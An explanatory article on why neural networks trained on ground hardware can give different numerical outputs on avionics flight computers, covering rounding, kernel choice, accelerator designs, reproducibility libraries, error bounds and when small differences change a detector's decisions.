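# How hardware, software and training environments change neural networks in avionics, and what can still be guaranteed

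## What changes between training a network and flying it?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. During training, a computer sets the weights by working through examples. Aircraft makers want neural networks for jobs that are hard to write down as rules, such as finding a runway or another aircraft in a camera image. Avionics, the electronics on board an aircraft, must meet strict safety requirements, and the computers that are good at training networks were not built to meet them. So a developer trains the network on the ground, freezes the weights, and installs the result on a different kind of computer in the aircraft. Ideally, the network would do exactly what it did on the ground, but it may not, and showing how close it comes takes some work.

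### A network that looks for aircraft

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes a traffic detector made by Daedalean, a company in Zurich. A camera on the nose of the aircraft takes 12-megapixel pictures. Ordinary software masks out any part of the aircraft itself, rescales the colours to a fixed mean and spread, and cuts the picture into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels, roughly fifty per frame. The network takes these tiles and returns a set of boxes, each of which should enclose one flying object. Every box comes with a confidence for each category: fixed-wing aircraft, rotorcraft, drone, unknown, or no object. The box is assigned the category with the highest confidence. A tracker, also ordinary software, links boxes from successive frames into tracks and sends them to the pilot's display or to a flight computer.

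The network is a graph of operators, each of which does one step of the computation and passes its result on. A convolution slides a small grid of weights across the image, multiplying and adding at every position. A pooling operator shrinks the result, for instance by keeping only the largest number in each small patch. An activation function transforms the numbers nonlinearly, often by turning every negative value into zero. A classic network for reading handwritten digits is a chain of eleven operators, five of which have weights. The traffic detector is much larger. Cima and colleagues estimate roughly 100 million weights and ten trillion operations per second for a network that processes six 12-megapixel frames a second.

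For a chain of three operators f, g and h, the network computes h(g(f(x))) for an input x. Working out that value is inference, also known as a forward pass. Training needs more. A loss function L measures how far the output lies from the answer that people have attached to the example, and a backward pass then works out how much each weight contributed to the loss. For a weight w in the first operator, the chain rule of calculus gives

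∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂h · ∂h/∂g · ∂g/∂f · ∂f/∂w

During training, the computer repeatedly shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, sometimes for millions of steps. The developer then stops training, and the weights no longer change in the aircraft. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) notes that the US regulator distinguishes this "learned" AI from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in service, and that its first approvals will be for learned AI.

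### Two environments

The learning environment is the hardware and software a developer uses to train the network and first evaluate it. The inference environment is the hardware and software that run the network in flight, which is a very different task.

| | Learning environment | Inference environment |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Forward and backward passes | Forward passes only |
| Data | Large stored datasets | Live images, a few at a time |
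| Deadline | None | Real time, frame after frame |
| Usual hardware | Clusters of graphics processors, sometimes rented | Certified or custom-built processors |
| Usual software | General frameworks such as PyTorch | Code built for one flight computer |
| Failure | Costs time, if someone notices it | Can affect the safety of the flight |

A developer could in principle use the same machines to train a network and to fly it, but Cima and colleagues think this unlikely for airborne systems because the requirements conflict. Training benefits from high throughput and the freedom to try many designs. A flight computer has to finish each computation within a known time, survive heat and cold, and come with evidence about how it works inside.

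Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics supplier, count "deployment divergence" among the basic obstacles to certifying machine learning. They mean that differences between the training and deployment environments can introduce subtle discrepancies unless developers rigorously control those differences. They don't quantify the discrepancies.

### From a line of Python to a chip

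Following one convolution down through the learning environment shows where discrepancies can enter. The developer writes a line of Python in a framework, usually PyTorch or TensorFlow. The framework tracks the graph but generally calls a kernel library for the heavy arithmetic. A kernel is a low-level program that carries out one operator on one type of processor, and a library such as NVIDIA's cuDNN holds several kernels for the same convolution. The fastest depends on the size of the data and the exact chip, so cuDNN has functions that search for it, either by rule of thumb or by trying them all.

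The layer below the library, CUDA on NVIDIA hardware or ROCm on AMD hardware, launches kernels on blocks of data. Below that, the driver moves data between memories and schedules the work on the chip. NVIDIA publishes the instruction set of a virtual machine, PTX, but proprietary software translates PTX into the instructions the chip executes, and the result can depend on the chip model.

A developer who writes "convolution" does not directly decide which kernel runs, and often cannot inspect the last steps. The upper layers can be inspected, but they are huge. In April 2021, TensorFlow alone had more than 9,500 source files in C++ and 3,000 in Python. If a cloud provider owns the cluster, the developer must also trust that the provider's machines executed the expected instructions.

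The flight computer has its own hardware and software stack, and any layer of it may differ from the training stack. On custom hardware, a model compiler translates the network into instructions for that chip, and a real-time operating system runs the program.

### The function and its execution

Consider the smallest useful convolution. The input x is a grid of four by four numbers, the weights w form a grid of three by three, and the output y is two by two. Each output number is a sum of nine products:

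y(r, c) = Σ x(r+i, c+j) · w(i, j), with i and j running from 0 to 2

In exact arithmetic, the nine products have the same sum in any order. A simple program adds them one after another. A kernel for a graphics processor splits the work among many parallel units and may combine the products in a different order. Because a computer rounds as it adds, the two totals can differ in their last digits even though neither program has a bug.

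Cima and colleagues distinguish the abstract function defined by the graph and its weights from an execution of the network. The function has exactly one value for every input, while an execution also depends on the kernels, the chip, and how the machine stores weights and images. They conclude that the network at the end of training is not really an abstract function, because a developer can only evaluate it in the learning environment. It therefore makes sense to distinguish the trained model, which is the network as it runs in the learning environment when training ends, from the target model, which is the network as implemented and executed in the inference environment. Between them there may be a model description, a written specification of operators, connections and weights that does not depend on either machine.

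The distinction determines what each piece of evidence applies to. An error rate measured on the training cluster applies to the trained model, and a theorem about the graph applies to the abstract function. Neither yet applies to the target model, which is the only one that flies.

Repeatability in flight does not guarantee that a network will produce the same outputs as it did on the training hardware. Daedalean's traffic detector is now a product called PilotEye. In AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye*, a profile from the US pilots' association, the company's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, says of it, "Given the same input, it will always produce the same output." This property is valuable, and training hardware does not always have it, since parallel kernels can vary from run to run. But two machines can each be perfectly repeatable and still produce different outputs from the same input.

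### Where the model crosses over

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and their equipment in the European Union, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does so in the United States. Under DO-178C, the standard that both accept for airborne software, developers trace every line of code to a requirement and verify that the code meets it. How rigorously they must do this depends on the development assurance level (DAL), which ranges from E to A, the highest, according to how bad a failure would be. Daedalean (2022) was aiming for level C for its pilot aids, including traffic detection, and up to level A for a later system that would fly the aircraft by itself.

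Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. Requirements descend on the left, from the aircraft to its systems to individual software and hardware items, and verification climbs back up on the right. A learned network fits this model badly, partly because the V has no stage for collecting data or training. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, also point out that engineers cannot trace a weight to a requirement the way they trace a line of code.

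EASA and Daedalean studied this problem in two joint projects. The first, from July 2019 to March 2020, produced *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*, or CoDANN, which used a camera-based landing aid as its example. It dealt mainly with how far good results on known data extend to new data, and largely left out the computers that train and run the network. The second project ended in May 2021 and produced CoDANN II, which covers those computers and uses the traffic detector as its example. The partners reissued CoDANN II in January 2024 with an appendix on graphics processors that they had first withheld for confidentiality reasons, according to EASA's web notice *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024). Both reports come from a regulator and a company with a product to certify, and CoDANN II has a disclaimer saying it is not binding. Its chapter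 on the training and operating environments relies on careful analysis rather than experiments. EASA drew on both reports for its later guidance, but binding rules are still being prepared. The agency's first proposal, from November 2025, was still awaiting responses to public comments in September 2026, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026).

The first report stretched the V into a W, with a second, smaller V for learning in the middle. Its steps run as follows.

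1. Engineers write the requirements for the system and assign some of them to the network.
2. In data management, they collect and label images and divide them into sets for training, validation and testing.
3. In learning process management, they choose candidate designs, measures of success, and the hardware and software for training.
4. In model training, they train the candidates, compare them on the validation set and keep the best.
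5. In learning process verification, they evaluate that one trained model on the test set, study its failures and estimate how it will perform on new images.
6. In model implementation, they convert the model, shrink or speed it up where necessary, and build it for the flight hardware.
7. In inference model verification and integration, they check the accuracy, execution time and memory use of the target model.
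8. In independent data and learning verification, they confirm that the earlier steps used the data correctly and that the data fit the requirements.
9. Finally they verify the system against the requirements of the first step.

The model moves from one environment to the other in step 6. Any evidence from step 5 describes the network before the move, and step 7 has to establish how much of that evidence still applies.

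Programmers also write and compile conventional avionics software on office computers before moving it to the aircraft. But a compiler starts from source code that people wrote and others can read, whereas the learning environment helps to determine the weights themselves. The hardware and software of the learning environment therefore influence which function the developer ends up with, and the inference environment influences how closely the aircraft computes that function.

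### Same outputs, or same performance

The trained model and the target model can differ for several reasons. Machines round numbers and add them in different orders, which can change the result. Conversion can also introduce differences, because two frameworks may give operators of the same name different default settings or encode the input image differently. Developers often replace 32-bit floating-point numbers with 8-bit integers so that the network runs fast enough. The processor affects timing as well as results. Differences can also arise during training, before the model is transferred, because training the same design on the same data with different equipment can produce different weights.

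For all of these, whether the target model gives the same outputs as the trained model is a separate question from whether it performs as well. If every output matches to the last bit, accuracy is the same, though execution time may differ. But a model can also remain as accurate when its outputs change. Cima and colleagues cite an experiment by Li and colleagues, who removed the least important parts of an image-recognition network, VGG-16, and trained the rest a little further. The smaller network needed about 30% fewer arithmetic operations and computed a different function, but its error rate on a standard set of test images was 6.60%, compared with 6.75% for the original.

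However, an average of this kind can hide lost detections if new ones offset them. A flight version of the traffic detector might find as many aircraft in a test set as the trained model did, but miss a glider that the trained model had found.

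## Why does the same network give different numbers on different machines?

A network that classifies pictures of clothing identifies one picture as a shirt, with a confidence of 0.98742348 on an Intel i7-9700 processor and 0.98742346 on an AMD Threadripper 2950X. The weights and the picture are the same, and neither machine is faulty. *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) gives this example and investigates the causes of such differences on 75 platforms. Nearly all of these differences start with rounding.

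### Rounding and the order of addition

Neural networks often work with 32-bit floating-point numbers. Each has one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent e and 23 for a fraction f, and its value is normally

±(1 + f) × 2^e, where f is a multiple of 2^−23 from 0 up to just below 1

Neighbouring numbers are therefore 2^(e−23) apart, and the gap widens as the numbers grow. It is about 0.0000001 for numbers just above 1, but 8 for numbers around 100,000,000. If the exact result of an operation falls inside a gap, the processor stores a neighbouring number instead, normally the nearest, which introduces a rounding error of up to half a gap.

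Rounding makes the order of a sum matter. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) gives 0. The second bracket should equal −99,999,999, but the nearest number the machine can store is −100,000,000, so the 1 is lost. The effect is smaller when the numbers are similar in size, but it still occurs. If a machine adds √2, e and π in 64-bit arithmetic, the sixteenth digit of the total depends on which pair it adds first.

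Convolutions and matrix products consist almost entirely of long sums, so two machines can round differently at many points in a network as large as the traffic detector's.

### How processors add

Most processors have vector instructions, which perform the same operation on several numbers at once. A 128-bit register holds four 32-bit numbers, a 256-bit register eight and a 512-bit register sixteen. To add up a long list, the processor keeps a separate running total in each position, or lane, and combines the totals at the end. For example, the true sum of 100,000,000, 1, −100,000,000 and 1 is 2. A program that adds these numbers one by one gets 1, because it loses the first 1 to rounding. With two lanes, one lane adds the two large numbers, which cancel, and the other adds the two 1s, so the result is 2. Wider registers have more lanes, which changes the order of addition again. Splitting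 the work among several cores also changes the order, because each core computes a partial sum.

Machines can also differ in how they compute a × b + c. A processor can multiply, round, add and round again, or it can use a fused multiply-add, a single instruction that rounds only at the end. Let a and b both be 1 + 2^−12, and let c be −(1 + 2^−11). The exact product of a and b is 1 + 2^−11 + 2^−24, and rounding it to a 32-bit number drops the last term. With two roundings the result is 0, and with one it is 2^−24, or about 0.00000006. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) points out that compilers fuse operations opportunistically and choose differently for different processors, so the same source code can round once on one machine and twice on another.

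Recent graphics processors (GPUs) also have dedicated circuits for multiplying small matrices, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores and AMD calls matrix cores. They typically take inputs in reduced precision, such as 16 bits, and add several products in one step. On many designs, the circuit shifts the products to a common scale, cuts off whatever extends beyond a fixed width, and adds the rest. The manufacturers don't document the details. Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026), in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*, worked them out by feeding in numbers for which each possible design would give a different answer. They then wrote software models of the circuits. For the newest AMD design they tested, the final model matched the hardware on at least ten million random inputs in every reduced-precision format. Their comparison with NVIDIA's chips shows how little the designs have in common,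 here for 16-bit half-precision inputs:

| Accelerator | Products added in one step | Binary places kept when aligning products | Rounding of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 8 | 24 | Towards zero |
| NVIDIA H100, B200 | 16 | 25 | Towards zero |
| AMD MI100 | 4 | All | To nearest |
| AMD MI300X | 8 | 24 | To nearest |

None of these units conforms to IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors, and Khattak and colleagues conclude that no software setting can make the different designs agree. In their simulations of large matrix products, the B200 had larger errors than the AMD chips, and its errors grew with the size of the matrices, which they attribute to its rounding towards zero. The earlier *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) covers NVIDIA's units in the same way, from the V100 to the B200.

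Machines can also differ in how they compute exponentials. Many networks end in a softmax, which turns a list of scores z into confidences by computing exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j). IEEE 754 fixes the rounding of additions and multiplications but leaves manufacturers and library writers free to approximate exponentials. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that on NVIDIA GPUs, the results of the fast hardware instructions for exponentials, reciprocals and inverse square roots can differ from the correctly rounded value by up to two units in the last place. Software libraries for such functions also differ from each other, and sometimes from their own earlier versions.

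Finally, processors handle very small numbers differently. Below 2^−126 (about 10^−38), 32-bit numbers gradually lose digits as they approach zero. Arithmetic with these "subnormal" numbers is slow, and some chips replace them with zero. Donaghy and colleagues report that Apple's GPUs do this, while NVIDIA's GPUs and ordinary processors keep them by default. Values near 10^−38 rarely matter to a network, but half-precision numbers become subnormal below 2^−14 (about 0.00006), and a weight could plausibly be that small. When Khattak and colleagues multiplied a half-precision input of 2^−24 by 1 on AMD's MI200-series chips, the result was 0. The generations of AMD chips before and after that series keep such numbers.

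These mechanisms are deterministic. If the same program splits the work in the same way on the same chip, it rounds in the same places every time. The mechanisms explain differences between machines, but they don't explain why one machine would give two answers for the same input.

### Several ways to compute a convolution

Programs can also use different formulas for the same convolution. The direct method loops over the positions of the image. The matrix method copies the overlapping patches of the image into one large matrix and multiplies it by the weights, which takes more memory but suits the hardware better. Both methods compute the same products but may add them in different orders.

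Winograd's method changes the products themselves in order to save multiplications. In one dimension, with inputs d0 to d3 and weights g0 to g2, the direct method needs six multiplications to produce two outputs. Winograd's needs four:

m1 = (d0 − d2) · g0, and m2 = (d1 + d2) · (g0 + g1 + g2)/2

m3 = (d2 − d1) · (g0 − g1 + g2)/2, and m4 = (d1 − d3) · g2

The outputs are m1 + m2 + m3 and m2 − m3 − m4. In exact arithmetic, the first output equals the correct value, d0·g0 + d1·g1 + d2·g2. But m1 contains the term −d2·g0, which has to cancel with d2·g0 in m2 + m3, and after rounding the two may not cancel completely.

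The Fourier method converts the image and the weights into frequencies, where a convolution becomes one multiplication per frequency, and then converts the result back. Both conversions add rounding errors. GPU libraries contain all these methods because none is always fastest.

### The 75-platform study

Schlögl and colleagues measured how much these mechanisms matter in practice. They ran trained networks on 64 platforms with Intel or AMD CPUs and 11 with NVIDIA GPUs, most of them rented from Google or Amazon. They define a platform as a chip design with a given number of cores and memory size. Every platform ran TensorFlow 2.5.0 with identical libraries from a single software container.

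Three networks each processed three images on every platform. Two of them classify the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard set of test images. One has two convolutional layers and about 59,000 parameters, and the other is a ResNet-18 with 11 million. The third, a ResNet-50 with 25 million parameters, recognises weeds.

The team then sorted the platforms into equivalence classes, putting two platforms in the same class if their final outputs agreed to the last bit. If hardware made no difference, there would be only one class. The CPUs fell into 3 classes on the smallest network and 16 on each of the larger two, according to the supplement by Schlögl and colleagues. The GPUs added another 8 to 10, for a maximum of 26. On the weed network, every GPU model had its own class, and the only two GPU platforms that matched were both T4 cards, one at Amazon and one at Google. Predicted labels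 rarely changed (see the next section).

To find the cause on CPUs, the team ran ResNet-18 on nine chip designs with two cores each. This produced five classes, which they compared with the 169 hardware features that the chips report. The classes lined up with the chips' vector instructions. Intel's Sandy Bridge and Ivy Bridge, which lack the 256-bit AVX2 instructions, formed one class, and Haswell and Broadwell, which have them, formed another. Skylake and Cascade Lake, which have 512-bit instructions, formed a third. Ice Lake, which has a newer set of 512-bit instructions, formed a fourth, and the AMD chips formed the fifth. This is good evidence that vector instructions matter, but it doesn't show which instruction is responsible, because several features always occur together. AMD's chips also differ from Intel's in other ways.

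The number of cores also affected the outputs. With sixteen cores instead of two, the five classes shrank to three. The team's explanation is that each core's share of the work becomes too small to fill the wide registers, so newer chips use the same narrower instructions as older ones. Changing the core count could also move a single chip design into a different class, as on ResNet-18, where a two-core Skylake and a four-core Skylake gave different outputs. The number of cores a program may use is therefore part of a network's numerical configuration, just like the chip.

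On GPUs, the differences came from the choice of convolution algorithm. Before the first inference, TensorFlow timed the algorithms on random data and kept the fastest for each layer. A GTX 1650 and an RTX 2070 used the same algorithms for the first fifteen convolutions of ResNet-18. For the sixteenth, they used two variants of the matrix method that happen to give identical bits. For the last three, the RTX 2070 used the matrix method and the GTX 1650 used Winograd, and the outputs diverged there.

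The deviations can shrink as well as grow from layer to layer. Schlögl and colleagues counted how many of the 23 fraction bits agree before the first difference, taking the worst value in each layer's output. In isolated convolutions, agreement fell as the number of multiplications rose, and at 100 million multiplications the worst value had no matching fraction bits. Inside ResNet-18, however, activation functions that set negative values to zero tended to restore agreement, and after one convolution, two groups of platforms that had given different results matched again. Replacing one layer's weights and inputs with random numbers left the groups unchanged, which suggests that the grouping depends on the platform and the dimensions of the computation rather than on the picture.

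More digits helped, but so did fewer. On a set of fourteen CPU platforms, ResNet-18 produced nine classes in 32-bit arithmetic, four in 64-bit and three in 16-bit. (Integer formats can go further and remove the differences altogether, as a later section explains.)

The study covers one version of one framework from 2021, and the team kept compilers, libraries and drivers constant. A developer who moves a network to a flight computer usually changes all of these as well as the hardware, so there could be more than the 26 classes the study found from hardware alone.

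### Changing only the software

In more recent measurements, changing the software altered a network's outputs, although changing the processor did not. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, ran a small 32-bit network on four Raspberry Pi computers with three different ARM processor designs. With the default software, the outputs for 1,000 images were identical on all four. They then switched only the kernels on the newest board, from the default set to the XNNPACK library. All 1,000 outputs changed, and on average only about 15 of the 23 fraction bits still agreed.

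The four boards may have agreed because they carried out the same steps, so their agreement is weaker evidence about ARM chips than it seems. In a related test, the team found that the default software for these boards used generic kernels, which don't adapt to the processor. In some installations, the software also accepted a request for XNNPACK without an error and then ran the default kernels anyway, so anyone who relies on a particular kernel needs a record of which one ran.

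Cankaya found a similar sensitivity to software on data-centre GPUs. He compared the intermediate results of language models on an A100 under different versions of NVIDIA's CUDA software. Versions 12.8 and 12.9 gave bit-identical results. Results from versions 11.8 and 12.1 differed by 1 to 5%, which he traced to changes in how the matrix library selects kernels. The number format had the largest effect in his tests, followed by the implementation of attention (an operator in language models) and then the GPU model.

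### Two runs on one machine

The CPUs in the 75-platform study always repeated their own results exactly, but on the GPUs the output changed between runs in 39 of 99 combinations of card, network and image. The main reason was again that TensorFlow timed the candidate algorithms and picked the fastest. It timed each one only once, so other traffic on the data bus could change which it picked. On one P100 card, 33 runs of the same network on the same image used six different sequences of algorithms and produced four different outputs.

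TensorFlow has an option to use the first available algorithm instead of comparing the algorithms' speeds and choosing the fastest. But different GPUs support different algorithms, so two GPU models can still give different numbers.

Atomic additions are a less predictable cause. In an atomic addition, parallel units add their partial results to one memory cell in the order they finish, which depends on memory delays, temperature and clock speed. Cankaya tested NVIDIA GPUs for run-to-run differences. Once he had fixed the GPU model, the software, the number format, the batch size and the division of work among GPUs, atomic additions were the only remaining cause. They occurred only in certain kernels for compressed weights. One compressed version of the language model Qwen3-8B gave identical outputs on every run with one kernel but varied from run to run with another. Otherwise his outputs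 matched to the last bit, even on different physical cards at two cloud providers. This doesn't contradict the P100 result, because the software he tested selects kernels by fixed rules rather than by timing them.

Changes in batch size, the number of inputs a machine processes together, can make a repeatable system look random. *Detent* (2026) describes how software for running language models chooses kernels and splits sums according to batch size. A user who sends the same question twice may share the machine with more people the second time and get different bits. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab, in a post quoted by Willison (2025), identifies this as the main reason language-model services give varying answers. A flight computer isn't shared with other users, but the traffic detector processes each frame as a set of tiles. If the number of tiles that run together can vary, the output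 for a tile may vary with it, so the developer has to fix that number or show that it has no effect.

### What agreement costs

Engineers can write kernels that always add in the same order, whatever the batch size, but these are usually slower because they can't always divide each sum in the way that suits the hardware best. The research group LMSYS added such kernels to SGLang, its software for running language models. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that fifty trials produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode, which took 34% longer on average. SGLang builds on kernels from Thinking Machines Lab, and estimates of the slowdown from those kernels range from the 20% that Cankaya cites to the 61.5% that LMSYS cites, though these figures may not refer to the same workload. For matrix products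 alone, *LLM-42* (2026) measured a drop from 527 to 194 trillion operations per second.

The overhead has since fallen, at least for developers who have the resources to write special kernels. The Chinese company DeepSeek wrote its own for its V4 language model, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes their overhead as minimal. The method in *Detent* instead keeps the information used to select kernels constant, and runs at close to normal speed.

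All of these methods give repeatable results on one kind of machine, but agreement between different kinds is harder to achieve. RepOps, a library from the company Gensyn, gives identical bits on x86 and ARM processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues explain that it fixes the order of every sum, never fuses a multiplication with an addition, and replaces subnormal numbers with zero everywhere, because Apple's GPUs do so anyway. It also has its own versions of functions such as exp and tanh, according to *Verde* (2025), an earlier description of the library. In general, every machine has to behave like the least capable one in the group. When Gensyn trained a language model on eight H100 GPUs, RepOps was 12 times slower than PyTorch with 16-bit numbers, and about 7 times slower with 8-bit integers in its matrix products. The slowdown for inference alone could be different.

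Exact sums can avoid this penalty, because numbers added without rounding give the same total in any order. *CertiSum* (2026) uses exact sums in training with 4-bit numbers and reports identical bits on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, often with faster training than ordinary 16-bit methods. This doesn't contradict the finding that matrix units of different designs can't be made to give identical results, which applies to rounded sums. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) uses only integers and gets identical language-model outputs on ARM and x86 processors, but compares its speed only with its own unoptimised version.

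Very small networks can give the same results on different machines, even with floating-point numbers. *From Compression to Deployment* (2026) describes a network that gives bit-for-bit equivalent predictions on an 8-bit and a 16-bit microcontroller. Both run the same C program, which does floating-point arithmetic in software, so the results don't depend on the hardware.

A developer can also keep the fast kernels and predict their rounding. Cankaya wrote a CPU program that imitates each rounding step of an NVIDIA GPU, including the order of the sums and the errors of the hardware exponential. For one attention block of a language model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values bit for bit. This is strong evidence that the known mechanisms explain the whole difference, at least for that computation. But the program needs an exact description of both the chip and the kernels, and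 it does not yet cover some of the proprietary kernels that NVIDIA's library uses for short inputs on the H100. To predict a flight computer's output this way, a developer would need the same detail from its manufacturer or would have to work it out by testing the chip.

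## When does a small numerical difference change the decision?

A developer who can't predict every rounding step on a flight computer can still work out how large the total error could be and compare it with the gap between the network's two highest scores. A change in the seventh digit won't change the decision if those scores are 2.31 and 1.7, but it may if they agree to six digits.

### How errors pass through layers

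Some of the error in a layer's output comes from earlier layers, and the weights enlarge or shrink it on the way through. The rest comes from the layer's own arithmetic. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Spec2Weights*, combine the two in a bound that a program can compute layer by layer:

E_i = |W| · E_(i−1) + γ · (|W| · (|h| + E_(i−1)) + |b|)

E_i is the largest possible error in each output of layer i, and E_0 is zero. W holds the layer's weights, b holds the constants it adds, and h holds the exact values from the previous layer. The vertical bars remove minus signs. The factor γ is roughly n·u, where n is the number of inputs plus one and u is the largest relative error of a single rounding. For 32-bit numbers, u is 2^−24 (about 0.00000006).

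Suppose a unit has weights 0.5 and −2, and each of its inputs may be off by 0.001. The error it inherits from them is at most 0.5 × 0.001 + 2 × 0.001 = 0.0025, and may be smaller because the two errors can partly cancel. This bound holds for any order of addition, so it covers processors with different vector widths and core counts, but not Winograd or Fourier convolutions or matrix units that work in reduced precision.

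Schlögl and colleagues found that some activation functions restored agreement between platforms. These functions never enlarge an error. If one machine computes −0.300 and another −0.301, for example, the function outputs zero on both. But the bound on the error still grows with the size of the weights at every layer. *TAO* (2025), a method for checking whether a remote computer has run a network correctly, treats bounds for a whole deep network as impractical and computes a separate bound for each operator.

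### Worst-case and typical errors

Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic*, express the error as a change in the weights. Their network has p layers:

y = φ_p(A_p · φ_(p−1)(A_(p−1) · … φ_1(A_1 · x)))

Here x is the input, A_i is the matrix of weights in layer i, and φ_i is its activation function. They prove that the computed output is exactly what the network would give, without rounding, if its weights were A_i + ΔA_i. To a close approximation,

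|ΔA_i| ≤ (n + ℓ/κ) · u · |A_i|

In this formula, n is the number of inputs to the layer and u is the rounding error as above. ℓ is the error of the software's activation function in multiples of u; for tanh, the team found a value of 2. The condition number κ = |z · φ′(z) / φ(z)| gives the percentage change in the activation's output when its input z changes by 1%. Where tanh flattens out, κ is close to zero and the bound becomes large, because only a large change in the weights could reproduce even a small error in the output. Multiplying the bound by a condition number for the whole network, which measures how much small changes in the weights and the input affect the output, gives a bound on the output's relative error.

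The term n·u assumes that all rounding errors push in the same direction. If they average zero and earlier errors don't predict later ones, they partly cancel, and λ√n replaces n. The constant λ sets the confidence: for a single sum, the bound holds with a probability of at least 1 − 2·exp(−λ²/2). If the weights and inputs are also independent and the weights scatter evenly around zero, the layer's size drops out altogether. For a layer with 784 inputs in 32-bit arithmetic, leaving out the activation term, the three bounds are:

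| Assumption | Bound on the relative change in weights | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | n·u | 0.000047 |
| Errors partly cancel, λ = 1 | λ√n·u | 0.0000017 |
| Weights also centred on zero | About 2.5·u | 0.00000015 |

Beuzeville and colleagues trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network to classify pictures of clothing, and measured the errors on ten test images during training. The probabilistic bound followed the trend of the errors but was too high, and the worst-case bound was even higher. The bound for weights centred on zero was much closer to the measured errors. The weight changes that would explain the errors were about ten times smaller for the convolutional network than for the fully connected one. The two networks still had output errors of about the same size, because the convolutional network's output was about ten times more sensitive to such changes.

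The probabilistic bound is better at describing typical errors than at guaranteeing a limit. The experiments used λ = 1, for which the formula's minimum probability that the bound holds is below zero, so it guarantees nothing. The fully connected network has about 900,000 weights, so λ must be about 7.5 to keep the chance of exceeding the bound anywhere in the network below one in a million. This raises the first layer's bound from 28u to 210u, compared with a worst-case bound of 784u. The probabilistic bound also assumes that rounding errors average zero, which is false on matrix units that always round towards zero, as NVIDIA's do.

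### The margin rule

A classifier picks the category with the highest score. Suppose no score differs by more than ε between the trained model and the target model. At worst, the highest score falls by ε and another rises by ε, so the gap between them shrinks by 2ε. If the trained model's highest score exceeds every other score by more than 2ε, the target model will therefore pick the same category.

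Suppose the trained model scores an object 2.31 for "drone" and 2.30 for "rotorcraft", a gap of 0.01. If each score can shift by up to ε = 0.004, the worst case is 2.306 against 2.304, and "drone" still wins. With ε = 0.006, the scores could become 2.304 and 2.306, and "rotorcraft" would win. The order might also stay the same, for example if both scores fell by 0.006.

The rule depends on how much the two machines' results differ, but a rounding bound usually limits how far each machine's result is from the exact one. Two results that are each within ε of the exact result can differ by up to 2ε, so a gap measured on one machine has to exceed 4ε for the rule to apply.

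If there are few enough possible inputs, a developer can check the margin for every one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this for a small network that reads Roman numerals from 1 to 3,999, and found a margin 57 times the error bound. Developers can't list every possible camera image, so they need some other reason to expect a wide margin in a vision network.

*A Framework for Semi-Automatic Precision and Accuracy Analysis* (Lauter and Volkova, 2020) assumes that the winning category always has a confidence of at least 60%, and calculates that the scores entering the softmax can then each be off by about 0.0165. The 2ε rule allows each score to be off by about 0.2, because the runner-up has a confidence of at most 40%, which puts the two scores at least ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, apart. Lauter and Volkova's software analysis showed that eight significant bits would be enough for a digit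 classifier and for MobileNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, although analyzing MobileNet took about four hours per category. These results depend on the 60% assumption, and a detector's confidence may be much lower when the object is a distant speck.

### Where outputs jump

A detector makes many yes-or-no decisions besides picking a category. Suppose it reports a box only if its confidence is at least 0.5. If the confidence for an aircraft is 0.5000001 on one machine and 0.4999999 on another, only the first machine reports the aircraft. The threshold is the same on both machines, so they make the same decision if the confidence is more than ε from 0.5.

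Detectors also tend to draw several boxes around one object. Many remove the extras by non-maximum suppression, which *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2022) describes. The program measures how much two boxes overlap by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover together. If the result exceeds a threshold, often 0.5, and both boxes have the same category, the program keeps only the one with the higher confidence.

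A tiny change in confidence can change the number of objects detected. For example, suppose three boxes are in a row, and B overlaps both A and C, but A and C don't overlap each other. If A has a confidence of 0.8001, B 0.8000 and C 0.7, the program keeps A and C and removes B. If B has a confidence of 0.8002 instead, the program keeps B and removes A and C, leaving one object instead of two.

*Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning* (2025) describes a detector whose results agreed closely on a CPU and a GPU until the program sorted the boxes for non-maximum suppression. Small numerical differences changed the order of the boxes, which changed the final detections. Sorting by confidence and then by position restored agreement. The position rule breaks exact ties, but it can't help if two machines compute slightly different confidences that rank the same boxes in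 opposite orders.

Rounding to whole pixels causes smaller jumps. An edge at 117.4999 becomes 117, while one at 117.5001 becomes 118. Shifting a 10-by-10-pixel box by one pixel reduces its overlap with the original to 90/110, or 0.82. *SysNoise* (2023) reports that hardware makers supply their own closed versions of these last steps, which often give different results.

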